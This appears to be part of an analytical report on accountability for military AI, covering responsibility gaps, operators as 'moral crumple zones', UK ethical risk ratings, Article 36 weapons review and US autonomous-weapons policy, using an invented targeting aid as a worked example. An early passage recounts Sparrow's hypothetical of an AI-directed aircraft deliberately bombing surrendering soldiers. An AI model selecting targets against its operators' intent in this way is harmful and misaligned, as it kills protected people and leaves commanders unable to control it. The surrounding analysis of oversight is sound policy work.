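In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the problem to war and adds the moral premise that fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths, because otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. On this view, grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were.

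Sparrow then imagines an aircraft directed by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine has not malfunctioned, and its orders were clear. The programmers are not to blame if they disclosed the risk, or if the machine has learned enough that its choices no longer trace back to them. The commander would be responsible for a stray artillery shell, but this machine picks its own targets. The more freely it does so, the less fair it is to blame the person who sent it. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but can't bear responsibility themselves. Using the weapons is therefore unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

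This argument is about machines that barely existed in 2007, and Sparrow says that the autonomous weapons of the time were still comparable to other long-range weapons. Sparrow also accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is at fault, and rules out a weapon only if it *typically* makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible. But Sparrow extends the worry to decision aids. A fighter pilot who relies on software to tell friend from foe makes the final decision based on decisions the software has already made. The video aid's operator is in the same position, but has less training and a worse view than the pilot.

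### Operators who absorb the blame

In practice somebody usually gets the blame, although Matthias and Sparrow worry that nobody will be responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the blame tends to fall on the nearest operator. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash.

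Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, when it was actually draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. A blocked filter had started the accident, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with it. Newspapers reported "human error", meaning the operators' errors.

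The second is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled an aircraft they could have recovered. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and was replacing them, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft. The controls also gave neither pilot any sense of what the other was doing. Elish points out that certification treats an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the aircraft still crashes after that, the failure is therefore treated as the pilot's.

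Two cases can't show how often this happens, and Elish chose them to illustrate a concept. She accepts that the plant operators' actions made the accident worse. She also gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose manufacturer was blamed after a software error gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the case by the time the story became public. This suggests that armed forces could avoid naming a culprit in the first week as a practical precaution.

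The video aid could easily create a crumple zone. Suppose an operator gets 300 flags a shift, 30 of them false, and rejects 90% of the false ones. The chance of rejecting all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so at least one false flag will get through on about 24 shifts out of 25. If one of those flags leads to a strike, an inquiry will correctly find that the operator made an error. But whoever accepted a 90% rejection rate and a workload of 300 flags a shift had made such an error nearly certain.

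### Three replies

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for autonomous weapons. This is plausible because armies already deploy soldiers, whom nobody fully controls. A general does not choose where each soldier aims but is still responsible for the plan, the training and the supervision. However, a soldier who commits a crime can be punished too, and when a machine replaces the soldier, nobody can be assigned that share of the blame.

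The legal doctrine of command responsibility is narrower than the everyday military idea. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The law therefore requires both of Matthias's conditions, although "should have known" relaxes the first. It also requires that a subordinate committed a crime. Software can't commit one, and an operator who honestly mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle usually hasn't, so the doctrine would be little use in the snow case.

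The British ministry holds that the behaviour of an AI system is "not solely the responsibility of the operator", which is a good defence against treating operators as crumple zones. But sharing responsibility can dilute it. So many people worked on the Therac-25, from programmers to executives, that it was hard to see what the key individuals had done. The right remedy is to name a person for each contributing factor in advance, provided that someone also answers for how the factors combine. In the snow case, nobody was responsible for the loan, although each part had an owner.

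An officer can accept responsibility for a system before anything goes wrong, and both departments make this part of their handovers. I think this is the strongest reply because it changes what the officer needs to know and when.

The officer needs to know how often the aid goes wrong, and in which conditions, and must be free to refuse it. Nobody has to predict what it will do with a particular tractor. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers. Matthias calls this "a different point", but it is arguably the main one for a defence ministry.

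Sparrow would object that the farmers' relatives want someone to answer for the deaths but get only someone who answers for a procurement decision. That is a real loss, but if they are told "we knew the error rate and accepted it for these reasons", they learn who was responsible and why, and they can dispute the reasons.

### Does naming an officer close the gap?

The commanding officer in the mountains could have signed the same form in two different situations. In the first, the officer had received the model card, knew about the snow and could have grounded the aid, but used it anyway. In the second, the officer had received a two-page summary that left out the snow, along with an order to start using the aid that week.

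The form determines who must answer the inquiry's questions, but not whether that person deserves blame. Matthias begins by separating these two senses of responsibility: being able to explain your actions, and being a fair target for resentment or praise. The first officer is responsible in both senses. The second can explain very little and had little power to act differently, so blaming them only moves the crumple zone from the operator to the officer.

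The British directive partly addresses this by requiring teams to analyse how they divide tasks between people and AI, so that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. But this requirement alone does not give the officer control. The officer needs three things that being named on a form does not provide.

**Information rights.** Both departments require people to pass on information at a handover, but neither expressly lets the receiving officer demand the trial results behind a summary or refuse the system if the information is inadequate. A policy should grant both rights. It should also ensure that the officer is told about new versions and failures in other units after the handover. Britain partly does this by requiring RAISOs to have mechanisms that capture risks from other AI projects. The operator needs a much shorter version of the information, which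 in this case could be the single line "Do not use over snow."

**Authority to stop.** The British directive requires teams to halt a system when its ethical risks become unacceptable, but it does not specify who may give that order. The Australian policy settings have no clause on halting use. A workable rule would let any operator stop using the system for the current mission and let the commanding officer suspend its use across the unit. Only the official who accepted the risk, or someone more senior, could return it to service. Stopping can also put crews at risk, since the system may be the only thing watching a road for an ambush, so they need to practise working without it.

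Officers may also hesitate to use this authority to ground an aid. In June 2026 the Defence Secretary and senior leaders wrote to personnel about the importance of adopting AI faster than adversaries (Ministry of Defence, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, 2026). An officer who grounds an aid a month after such a letter needs to know that the policy supports them.

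**Protection for people who report concerns.** The operator may be the first person in the chain to notice that the aid keeps flagging snow-covered tractors. The British directive tells organisations to create a culture in which people of any rank feel safe to discuss problems, and refers to internal policy on reporting ethical concerns. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence promised to strengthen its existing routes for raising such concerns. It also favoured having working-level responsible AI officers in units, who would report incidents much as safety officers do. The Australian settings have no equivalent clause, though general law may offer some protection.

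A sergeant may feel safe reporting a problem without being protected from the consequences. If the report delays a popular project, the sergeant needs a route that bypasses the SRO, a deadline for a reply, and a rule against retaliation that somebody outside the project enforces. The report should also go into the handover file. Then, if the first unit's operators had complained about an early snowfall in October, the second unit's commanding officer would have read the complaint before signing.

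## Assessing ethical risk and deciding who approves

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 requires an ethical risk assessment for every AI project. How senior an officer must be to accept responsibility for the video aid depends on the rating from that assessment.

### When an assessment is due, and who takes part

The team must assess the risks at the start of a project and repeat the assessment whenever a change to the system's scope or outputs suggests that the risks have changed. It must also manage the risks throughout the system's life.

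The ministry's training cards on AI ethics, designed by a team from King's College London, give examples of such changes. The card *How often are ethical risk assessments required?* lists a move from office to operational use, an update that lets the system learn, and deployment in a new environment. Lending the aid to a unit in the mountains should therefore have triggered a new assessment before the unit used it in snow.

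The project team starts with a self-assessment. According to the card *How do you identify ethical risk?*, it then talks to the people with a stake in the system before consulting experts. For some systems the team might also consider an independent ethics panel. Senior leaders need advice from qualified staff when they review the risks.

Some groups are harder to consult than others. A project team cannot hold a workshop with the farmers a drone will film next year, so someone else has to represent them, perhaps an adviser on civilian harm. Otherwise the team will mostly consult people who want the drone to find more vehicles.

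### The triage toolkit

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm, built a toolkit for these assessments and showed it to the ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel in September 2024. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* describe two stages. In the first, the team makes a quick assessment using five questions, a question sheet for each ethical principle and a library of earlier uses of AI. If the project scores medium or higher, the team brings in experts and stakeholders for the second stage. High and very high scores also require more senior approval, with support from ethics experts. The team logs the risks, the safeguards and the benefits it hopes to gain.

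The card *The UK's AI Principles* reproduces the five questions. For the video aid, a team might answer them like this:

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to achieve? | Find military vehicles faster. The aid informs the operator's decision and the commander's. |
| Why are you using AI? | There is more video than people can watch. The alternatives are more analysts or fewer flights. |
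| Who might it affect, and how? | Farmers and drivers whom the drone films; troops who rely on its warnings; operators who have to live with a mistake. |
| Where will people use it? | Over desert, in daylight, with about four seconds for each flag. |
| How might it fail, and what would follow? | It flags a tractor and the operator accepts; a unit flies it over snow; somebody uses it to follow civilians; a unit leaves it switched off and drives into an ambush. |

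The ambush is included because the fifth question covers harm from not using a system as well as harm from using it. Teams following the card also start with the risks of the activity itself, with or without AI. This is sensible because tired analysts also mistake tractors for armoured vehicles, and the aid's error rate is hard to judge without comparing it with theirs.

Panel members wanted to know who would keep the risk log up to date and where the Ministry of Defence would find the expertise. Their concern about expertise proved well founded a year later, when the ministry reported that a shortage of qualified people was the most significant challenge in the statements from its responsible AI officers.

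### From a rating to an approver

The team rates each use of AI by combining the impact of a risk with its likelihood. JSP 936 has five ratings, which lead to three levels of approval:

| Residual rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary or, by exception, ministers |
| Major | Defence-level committees, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investment Approvals Committee |
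| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, such as the Army, which can delegate to its ordinary business processes |

A project too small for these committees to review on cost alone may still have to go to them, or even to ministers, because of its ethical risk. For AI components rated major or above, the team should also record why it chose AI over existing technology, and get the people who govern the project to agree with that reasoning.

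Residual risk determines who approves. This is the risk that remains if the planned safeguards are "in place and working as intended". The ministry distinguishes it from inherent risk, which is the risk before any safeguards, and from the target level that an organisation hopes to reach. Almost any weapon looks critical without safeguards, so a rule based on inherent risk would send nearly all of them to the same approver and give teams no reward for making them safer.

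An outsider cannot easily work out how a team should reach its rating. For the calculation, the principles card refers readers to JSP 892, the ministry's general policy on risk management. The toolkit forms Part 2 of JSP 936, which the public cannot currently get, according to the card on *JSP 936*. Dstl's presentation used a scale of medium, high and very high, while the principles card lists four ratings and leaves out "severe". The toolkit's scale may explain the directive's puzzling reference to "medium or high risk" projects.

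The public part of the directive also has no rule for combining several risks into one overall rating. The aid might pose a high risk to farmers, a modest one to operators and almost none to anyone else. Averaging these would understate the risk to farmers, so the overall rating should be the highest of the three.

### Weapons and contentious uses

The ministry singles out AI used for "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, and AI in novel or contentious applications. Teams must refer such projects to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which sets AI policy, and notify the Defence AI Centre, "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership".

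That condition seems to apply to weapons too. If so, a team that rates its own weapon as moderate risk would not have to refer it outside the organisation under this rule, although lawyers would still review it separately. The principles card has no such condition and describes these applications as going to top-level bodies.

The difference matters for the video aid. Because the aid cannot aim or fire, a team could argue that it plays no part in a kinetic effect, even though its flags are there only to help people decide what to attack. It would be simpler and safer to set a minimum level, so that any system that helps to choose targets goes at least to the defence-level committees, whatever its rating.

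### Rating the video aid

The grid below and all the numbers in this example are invented, because the ministry's guidance volume is not public. The columns show the chance that a harm occurs at least once in a year of use by one unit.

| Impact | Under 10% | 10–30% | 30–80% | Over 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted time | Minor | Minor | Minor | Moderate |
| Injury or damage to property | Minor | Moderate | Moderate | Major |
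| Civilian deaths | Moderate | Major | Severe | Critical |

The worst harm is an attack that kills civilians because the aid wrongly flagged their vehicle. Suppose the unit flies 200 shifts a year with 30 false flags in each, or 6,000 a year, and the operator rejects a share r of them. Suppose also that only one in 1,000 of the false flags the operator accepts leads to an attack, because the commander usually has other information. The expected number of wrongful attacks a year is then 6(1 − r). If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 1 − e^(−6(1 − r)).

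| False flags the operator rejects | False flags accepted in a year | Chance of a wrongful attack | Rating | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | Over 99% | Critical | Second Permanent Under Secretary |
| 70% | 1,800 | 83% | Critical | Second Permanent Under Secretary |
| 90% | 600 | 45% | Severe | Second Permanent Under Secretary |
| 97% | 180 | 16% | Major | Defence-level committees |
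| 99% | 60 | 6% | Moderate | The Army |

Suppose operators in the field have four seconds for each flag and reject 90% of false ones, though on a bad week they might manage only 70%. The team writes 99% in its assessment because rested operators managed that in a trial with ten seconds for each flag. Nobody has lied, since the trial did produce that figure. But using it lowers the rating from severe to moderate, even though the software is the same, and approval moves down two levels, from the Second Permanent Under Secretary to the Army itself.

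The commander's figure is also an assumption. Commanders may check less carefully if they hear that operators catch 99% of false flags. If one in 500 accepted false flags led to an attack, rather than one in 1,000, the chance in the bottom row would rise to 11% and the rating would rise to major.

The official definition of residual risk makes this mistake easy. An operator who is "working as intended" rejects false flags, so a team could take the definition to allow it to assume that the check nearly always succeeds. A careful team would use the rate it measured under a realistic workload. Elsewhere in the directive, the ministry requires teams to demonstrate performance with a confidence that matches the risk. This supports using the measured rate, but the clause is about AI components and does not mention operators.

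For a decision aid, this number matters most. At the advisory panel's December 2025 meeting, Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute pointed out that a false output does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. He concluded that efforts to reduce the risk must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). The number is also hard to measure. The Ministry of Defence recorded that, at the previous meeting in February, panel members heard that existing benchmarks for comparing human and AI performance were not yet effective, and that defence needed its own tests for people and machines working together.

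A team might be able to check the likelihood against past experience, but only if that experience has been recorded. In *Autonomous military targeting*, an article for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. If that is right, a British team has no solid record for testing a figure like one in 1,000.

The February 2026 strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, suggests the danger of relying on a safeguard that may not exist. In *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, the British campaign group Drone Wars puts the deaths from the American missiles at 157 or more, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military site but had been walled off for at least nine years. Drone Wars cites a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said that staff had only days to reassess more than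 a thousand potential targets, and that some staff expected the Maven software to flag out-of-date intelligence. After the strike, Maven's maker, Palantir, added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. The evidence is second-hand, the officials were anonymous, and the Pentagon had not published its findings when Drone Wars wrote. On this account, some staff trusted the software to catch their errors, the reverse of the video aid's assessment, in which the team trusts the operator to catch the software's.

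One remedy would be to make teams report two ratings, one with the operator's check at its measured rate and one with no check. The aid would be rated severe with the check and critical without it. An approver who saw "moderate" next to "critical" would know to ask about the operators.

### What the advisory panel can do

The AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which the ministry set up in 2021, has no power to correct an optimistic rating, and no project needs its approval. The Ministry of Defence describes it as an advisory body without decision-making authority, outside the formal governance structure. Its members come from defence, universities, industry and civil society. They helped to write the ethical principles, commented on draft policy and looked at real case studies.

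Lack of time has also limited the panel. In 2023 one of its members told a House of Lords committee that it had so far only given feedback on drafts, and that its experts "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues in an hour and a half (Drone Wars, *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee*, 2023). It met only twice in 2025, ten months apart, and at the second meeting members asked to meet more often.

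Until that year the Second Permanent Under Secretary, who approves severe and critical risks, chaired the panel. Members could therefore speak directly to the official who makes those decisions, but they discussed subjects such as AI agents rather than particular systems awaiting approval. By December 2025 the ministry was reorganising and had not confirmed a future chair.

It is unclear whether the panel will continue. In the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* (June 2026), ministers promised an AI Expert Advisory Group of technical, ethical and operational experts, "building on the foundations" of the panel. Drone Wars describes the group as a replacement for the panel. The announcement does not, and it gives the group no power to approve or block a project either.

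### American and NATO counterparts

The US Department of Defense took a looser approach with its Responsible AI Toolkit, which its Chief Digital and AI Office published in 2023. The toolkit takes a project team through a series of assessments, from identifying ethical and legal issues at the start to monitoring the system in use. It covers mostly the same issues as Dstl's version, with the advantage that outsiders could read it. But its use was voluntary, so projects with worrying results were not automatically referred to a more senior official. Its current status is uncertain, given the January 2026 order to align all AI guidance with the new strategy.

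In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence said that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was still developing a certification standard for responsible AI and good practice in managing risk. The ministry planned to use the results in later versions of JSP 936.

A certificate could save allies from repeating each other's checks, but each use would still need its own risk rating, because the same certified aid might pose a moderate risk over an empty desert and a severe one over a market town.

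### The case for deciding low down

The ministry says it manages risks "at the lowest appropriate level" to balance speed with safeguards. Most of its reasons are good. Its organisations use AI for personnel work and logistics as well as for targeting, and a permanent secretary who had to read every assessment could not read them properly. People close to a project also know more about it. Delay can also lead to deaths if the aid would have spotted an ambush.

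Ministers and commanders have pressed hard for speed. In June 2026 the Chief of the Defence Staff said that the side that adopts technology faster "will win" (Ministry of Defence, *Chief of Defence Staff speech at London Tech Week*). Cole and Wilkinson (2026) observe in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that a new government has since committed even more strongly to these ambitions. The principles card allows risk to be handled differently when a need is urgent, but it includes the warning that "doing something stupid faster than your opponent is not a strategic advantage".

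The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which ministers launched that June, will test this balance. It has exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls", although the government promises that the taskforce will work within strict policies and assurance processes. The announcement does not list the exemptions. The committees that approve major ethical risks also deal with requirements and spending, so a broad exemption could remove the middle level of approval in the table.

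The case for making decisions at a low level depends on the risk ratings being roughly right. The weak point is that the ratings come from teams that want to field their own systems. A team's assessment determines whether anyone outside its organisation reviews the system. If the team rates a severe risk as moderate, the decision stays within the organisation, where the error is least likely to be noticed.

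Suppliers can take self-assessment further. *AI Ethical Risk Assessment* (Kennedy-Long, 2026) discloses that the developer of NOVA, an AI training platform for defence, assessed the product against JSP 936 with writing help from NOVA itself. A companion document, *Statement of AI Ethics Assurance* (Kennedy-Long, 2026), rates the residual risk as moderate. That rating may well be fair for a training tool, and a person reviewed and signed the assessment. The ministry does not have to accept the assessment, but an approver who did would be relying entirely on the judgment of a supplier with a commercial interest in the product.

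The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommended that the ministry consider the "three lines" model that many companies use. In this model, the people who run a project own its risks, specialists elsewhere in the organisation oversee them, and internal auditors check both. JSP 936 includes elements of it but does not require the independent check.

Outsiders can do little to fill the gap. In its 2025 report on responsible AI, the ministry described its organisations' risk management as appropriate, but didn't say how many assessments they had done or how many systems received each rating. Some of this secrecy is necessary, since an enemy who read an assessment of the aid would learn how to fool it, but a blank form doesn't need to be secret. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, for civilian departments, is public and includes a workbook for recording risks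 and what teams did about them.

The ministry could keep decisions at a low level and still check them. Suppose an organisation has 100 systems rated moderate, and ten of them should be rated higher. If someone from outside the organisation re-rated fifteen chosen at random, the sample would have an 82% chance of including at least one of the ten. This would take a few weeks' work a year and would not delay any project. The ministry could also publish the number of ratings that changed without revealing anything about a particular system.

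## Legal review and senior approval of weapons

A British team that rates its own weapon as a moderate risk can keep the ethical decision inside its organisation, but the weapon still needs a legal review. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties, including Britain and Australia, to check the legality of every new weapon. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and reviews its weapons under departmental policy instead. Senior American officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

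### The Article 36 review

The duty of legal review applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. "New" means new to that state, so a country that buys a thirty-year-old missile for the first time still has to review it. Because the duty starts at the study stage, lawyers should see a design while engineers can still change it.

The test is whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances, which in practice means the uses the state expects, since a soldier can misuse any rifle. Suppose a company builds the video aid into an armed drone, which makes it part of a weapon. The reviewer would ask:

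1. Does customary law, or a treaty that binds the state, ban this type of weapon?
2. Does the weapon by its nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering?
3. Can its users direct it at a particular military target and limit its effects as the law requires?
4. Should the state expect it to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment?

Most of the answers depend on the missile. The aid matters mainly for the third question, because even a missile that lands within a metre of its aim point will kill a farmer if the aid's software misidentified the tractor as an armoured vehicle.

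A sensible minimum of evidence for the aid would be its false-flag rate in each kind of terrain and weather, the share of false flags that operators reject under a realistic workload, and the training crews will get. A single accuracy figure is not much use, because good results over desert can mask terrible results over snow.

This drone would probably pass, because a crew could use it lawfully in many conditions. Most of the review's value would therefore come from the limits the reviewer attaches, such as a ban on using the aid's flags over snow. The protocol does not require states to publish their reviews or let anyone else check them, so outsiders usually have to take them on trust.

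### When a software update needs a new review

A reviewer approves the weapon as it is at the time of review. If its software keeps learning in service, the weapon may no longer match the approved version a month later. A state can deal with this by freezing the software between releases, as the aid's maker does. It could also approve a range of permitted changes, though nobody can reliably predict everything a neural network might learn within that range.

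Even frozen software gets updates. An update that adds a new class of target needs a full review, but one that only changes the colour of the boxes around vehicles does not. The protocol has no rule for the cases in between. The US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is more helpful. It requires a legal review when the department modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon as well as when it buys one. Senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon again if a new version differs substantially from the approved one in its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures.

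The directive rightly compares each new version with the one that officials approved. Suppose the approved software wrongly flags 3% of civilian vehicles, and each monthly update adds 0.3 of a percentage point. No update looks substantial compared with the previous month's version, but after a year the rate is 6.6%, more than double what the officials accepted. The word "substantially" still leaves much of the judgement to the people who want to ship the update. A better rule would set numerical limits at the first review and require another legal review if the weapon exceeded any of them.

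Under the American wording, using an autonomous weapon approved for the desert in snowy mountains could require new approval, even if its software had not changed.

### Proportionality and precautions

The weapons review happens once per version, but two other rules of the protocol apply to every attack, however easily the weapon passed its review.

Article 51 sets out the rule of legal proportionality, which prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these, that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that a commander's decision is judged on what the commander knew or should have known beforehand, not on the harm the attack turned out to cause. "Concrete and direct" excludes vague benefits, such as a general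 hope of demoralising the enemy.

Article 57 sets out the precautions. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects. In addition:

- People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, that it has no special protection, and that the protocol allows them to attack it.
- They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid incidental civilian harm and in any event to minimise it.
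- They must not launch an attack that they may expect to be disproportionate.
- If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection or that the attack would be disproportionate, the attacker must cancel or suspend it.
- The attacker must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, unless circumstances do not permit.
- If several military objectives offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that is likely to endanger civilians least.

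### A strike suggested by the video aid

Suppose the aid flags a vehicle parked beside a farmhouse, and the operator accepts the flag. The commander must first verify that the vehicle is a military target, perhaps with a second camera or an intercepted radio message. If it is a civilian tractor, the commander may not attack it, however useful the strike might seem. The commander considers proportionality only if the vehicle is a military target.

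Suppose it is an armoured vehicle. A second program estimates who is in the farmhouse and what each available weapon would do to them. The figures are invented.

| Option | Average number of people in the house | Chance that each one dies | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb at night | 4 | 40% | 1.6 |
| Small missile at night | 4 | 5% | 0.2 |
| Small missile in mid-morning | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |

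This is useful for precautions. If the small missile would destroy the vehicle just as well, the commander should not use the large bomb. Waiting until morning would be better still, if the vehicle is likely to stay where it is.

The estimates can also mislead. The figure of four people is an average, and the camera cannot see through the roof. If thirty relatives are staying for a wedding, the small missile's expected toll rises from 0.2 to 1.5. The commander therefore needs to know where the figure came from and how old it is.

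Whether 0.2 expected deaths is excessive depends on what destroying the vehicle would achieve. The aid could give the same score of 0.9 to a vehicle that has broken down and poses no threat until it is repaired, and to one that is about to fire on a crowded town.

Better software might also have data on the battle plan and estimate the military advantage. It would still have no formula for weighing a farmer's life against a delay to an enemy column, because the law does not provide one. Someone could program a limit, such as one expected death per strike, but that person would then be making the judgment in advance, for vehicles and villages they had never seen. Such a limit is a good way to send difficult cases to a more senior officer, but it can't make every strike below it lawful. The duties in Article 57 fall on the people "who plan or decide upon an attack".

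Legal proportionality is also separate from proportionate controls, the management rule that riskier systems should have stricter safeguards. Even if a ministry chose the right controls for the aid, a commander could still use it to order a disproportionate attack.

### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09 adds policy requirements to the legal ones. Its central rule is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

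The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the 2012 version did not ban autonomous weapons or use the phrase "human in the loop". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the rule as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. On that reading, a commander could study an area, then send in a weapon to hunt tanks there for half an hour without further human involvement.

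The directive requires the weapon to finish its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator.

Four officials give the senior approvals. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior military officer, sign both times. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. They check seven points at each stage, and the standard rises from plans to evidence:

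| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Trials of the weapon, its training and its doctrine have demonstrated it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Failures | The design minimises them | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in use, data and environment |
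| Correcting mistakes | No separate check | Engineers have shown that they can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

At both stages, reviewers also check that the weapon fits the department's AI principles. Only the first review has a separate item on risks to people and objects that are not targets. Making that check at the design stage is sensible, but it would be worth repeating once test results exist.

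The Department of Defense defines "minimising" failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting the mission's objectives. This is a weaker standard than the word suggests. The definition specifically excludes reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything.

### Exemptions and the waiver

Four categories of weapon do not need the senior approvals:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
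- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks. They may engage only objects, such as missiles and drones.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jammers.

The second category would cover a ship that has to shoot down a dozen missiles at once. None of the last three categories allows a weapon to select people as targets. This is probably the most important limit in the directive, although the text never states it as a general rule.

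The directive does not cover mines or cyber capabilities, although some mines fit the everyday idea of an autonomous weapon fairly well, since they attack whoever sets them off long after the soldiers who laid them have left.

The department requires a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt from senior approval, but the directive does not assign that decision to anyone outside the organisation that wants the weapon. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs approval, but only if the organisation asks. British risk ratings have a similar weakness.

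The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the approvals in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the four approving officials. The directive does not define urgency or set a time limit. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the waiver one of the directive's significant loopholes.

However, it covers only the senior approvals and the checks that go with them, which is narrower than critics sometimes suggest. The requirements for a legal review, for testing and for a design that allows human judgment still apply because they are in other parts of the directive, but senior officials would no longer confirm that anyone had met them.

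It's hard to know how much the approvals have mattered. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either nobody had proposed a weapon that met the criteria, or any that did had received waivers. In 2023 it was still unclear whether any weapon had gone through the review.

Congress has since demanded more information. Basumallik and colleagues list three duties:

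- The act for fiscal year 2024 requires a briefing to the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.
- The act for 2025 requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys, including any with waivers.
- The act for 2026 requires written notice of each waiver within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, though it can have a secret annex.

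Under the last of these, the department does not have to notify Congress again if it extends a waiver beyond the period it reported. Basumallik and colleagues recommend closing this gap.

### Where the directive stood in late 2026

In June, the White House set a deadline of 3 September 2026 for updating the directive. It is unclear whether the department met it, so the rules described above are those of January 2023. If there is a new version, the defence committees should have been briefed on it, even if the text is not public.

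A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Secretary Hegseth about the dangers a rapid rewrite would pose to American troops, allies and partners. He asked how the department would manage the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the judgment of commanders and operators. These questions are worth asking of any new text, because a revision could keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and still weaken the requirement, for example by widening the exemptions.

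### The Senate committee's text

A statute would be harder to rewrite, and the department's Barrier Removal Board would have no authority over it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the framework largely followed a bill from two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the base text.

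| Subject | Directive, 2023 | Senate committee, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Designs must allow it | The department must ensure that personnel exercise it |
| Means to intervene | Clear procedures to switch functions on and off | Ways to intervene or terminate, and fail-safes that enable manual control |
| Records of target selection | No specific duty | Systems must keep the data and logic behind each selection |
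| Incidents | Monitoring of each weapon | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No specific rule | No autonomy or AI in a decision to launch or detonate one |

The small change in the first row is important because a weapon can allow for human judgment that its overworked crew never exercises. The Senate wording would make the department responsible when that happens.

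The records would help any inquiry into a strike. If the rule applied to the aid, the unit might have to keep the video frame, the score, the software version and the operator's response. A neural network's "logic" is harder to record, and the opaque version of the aid may provide little of it to store beyond the score.

The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its nuclear ban did not cover the use of AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to prohibit. The text would write the existing senior review into law and require the department's operational testing office to check that weapons work as expected. The same year's budget request proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave it with more work and far fewer staff.

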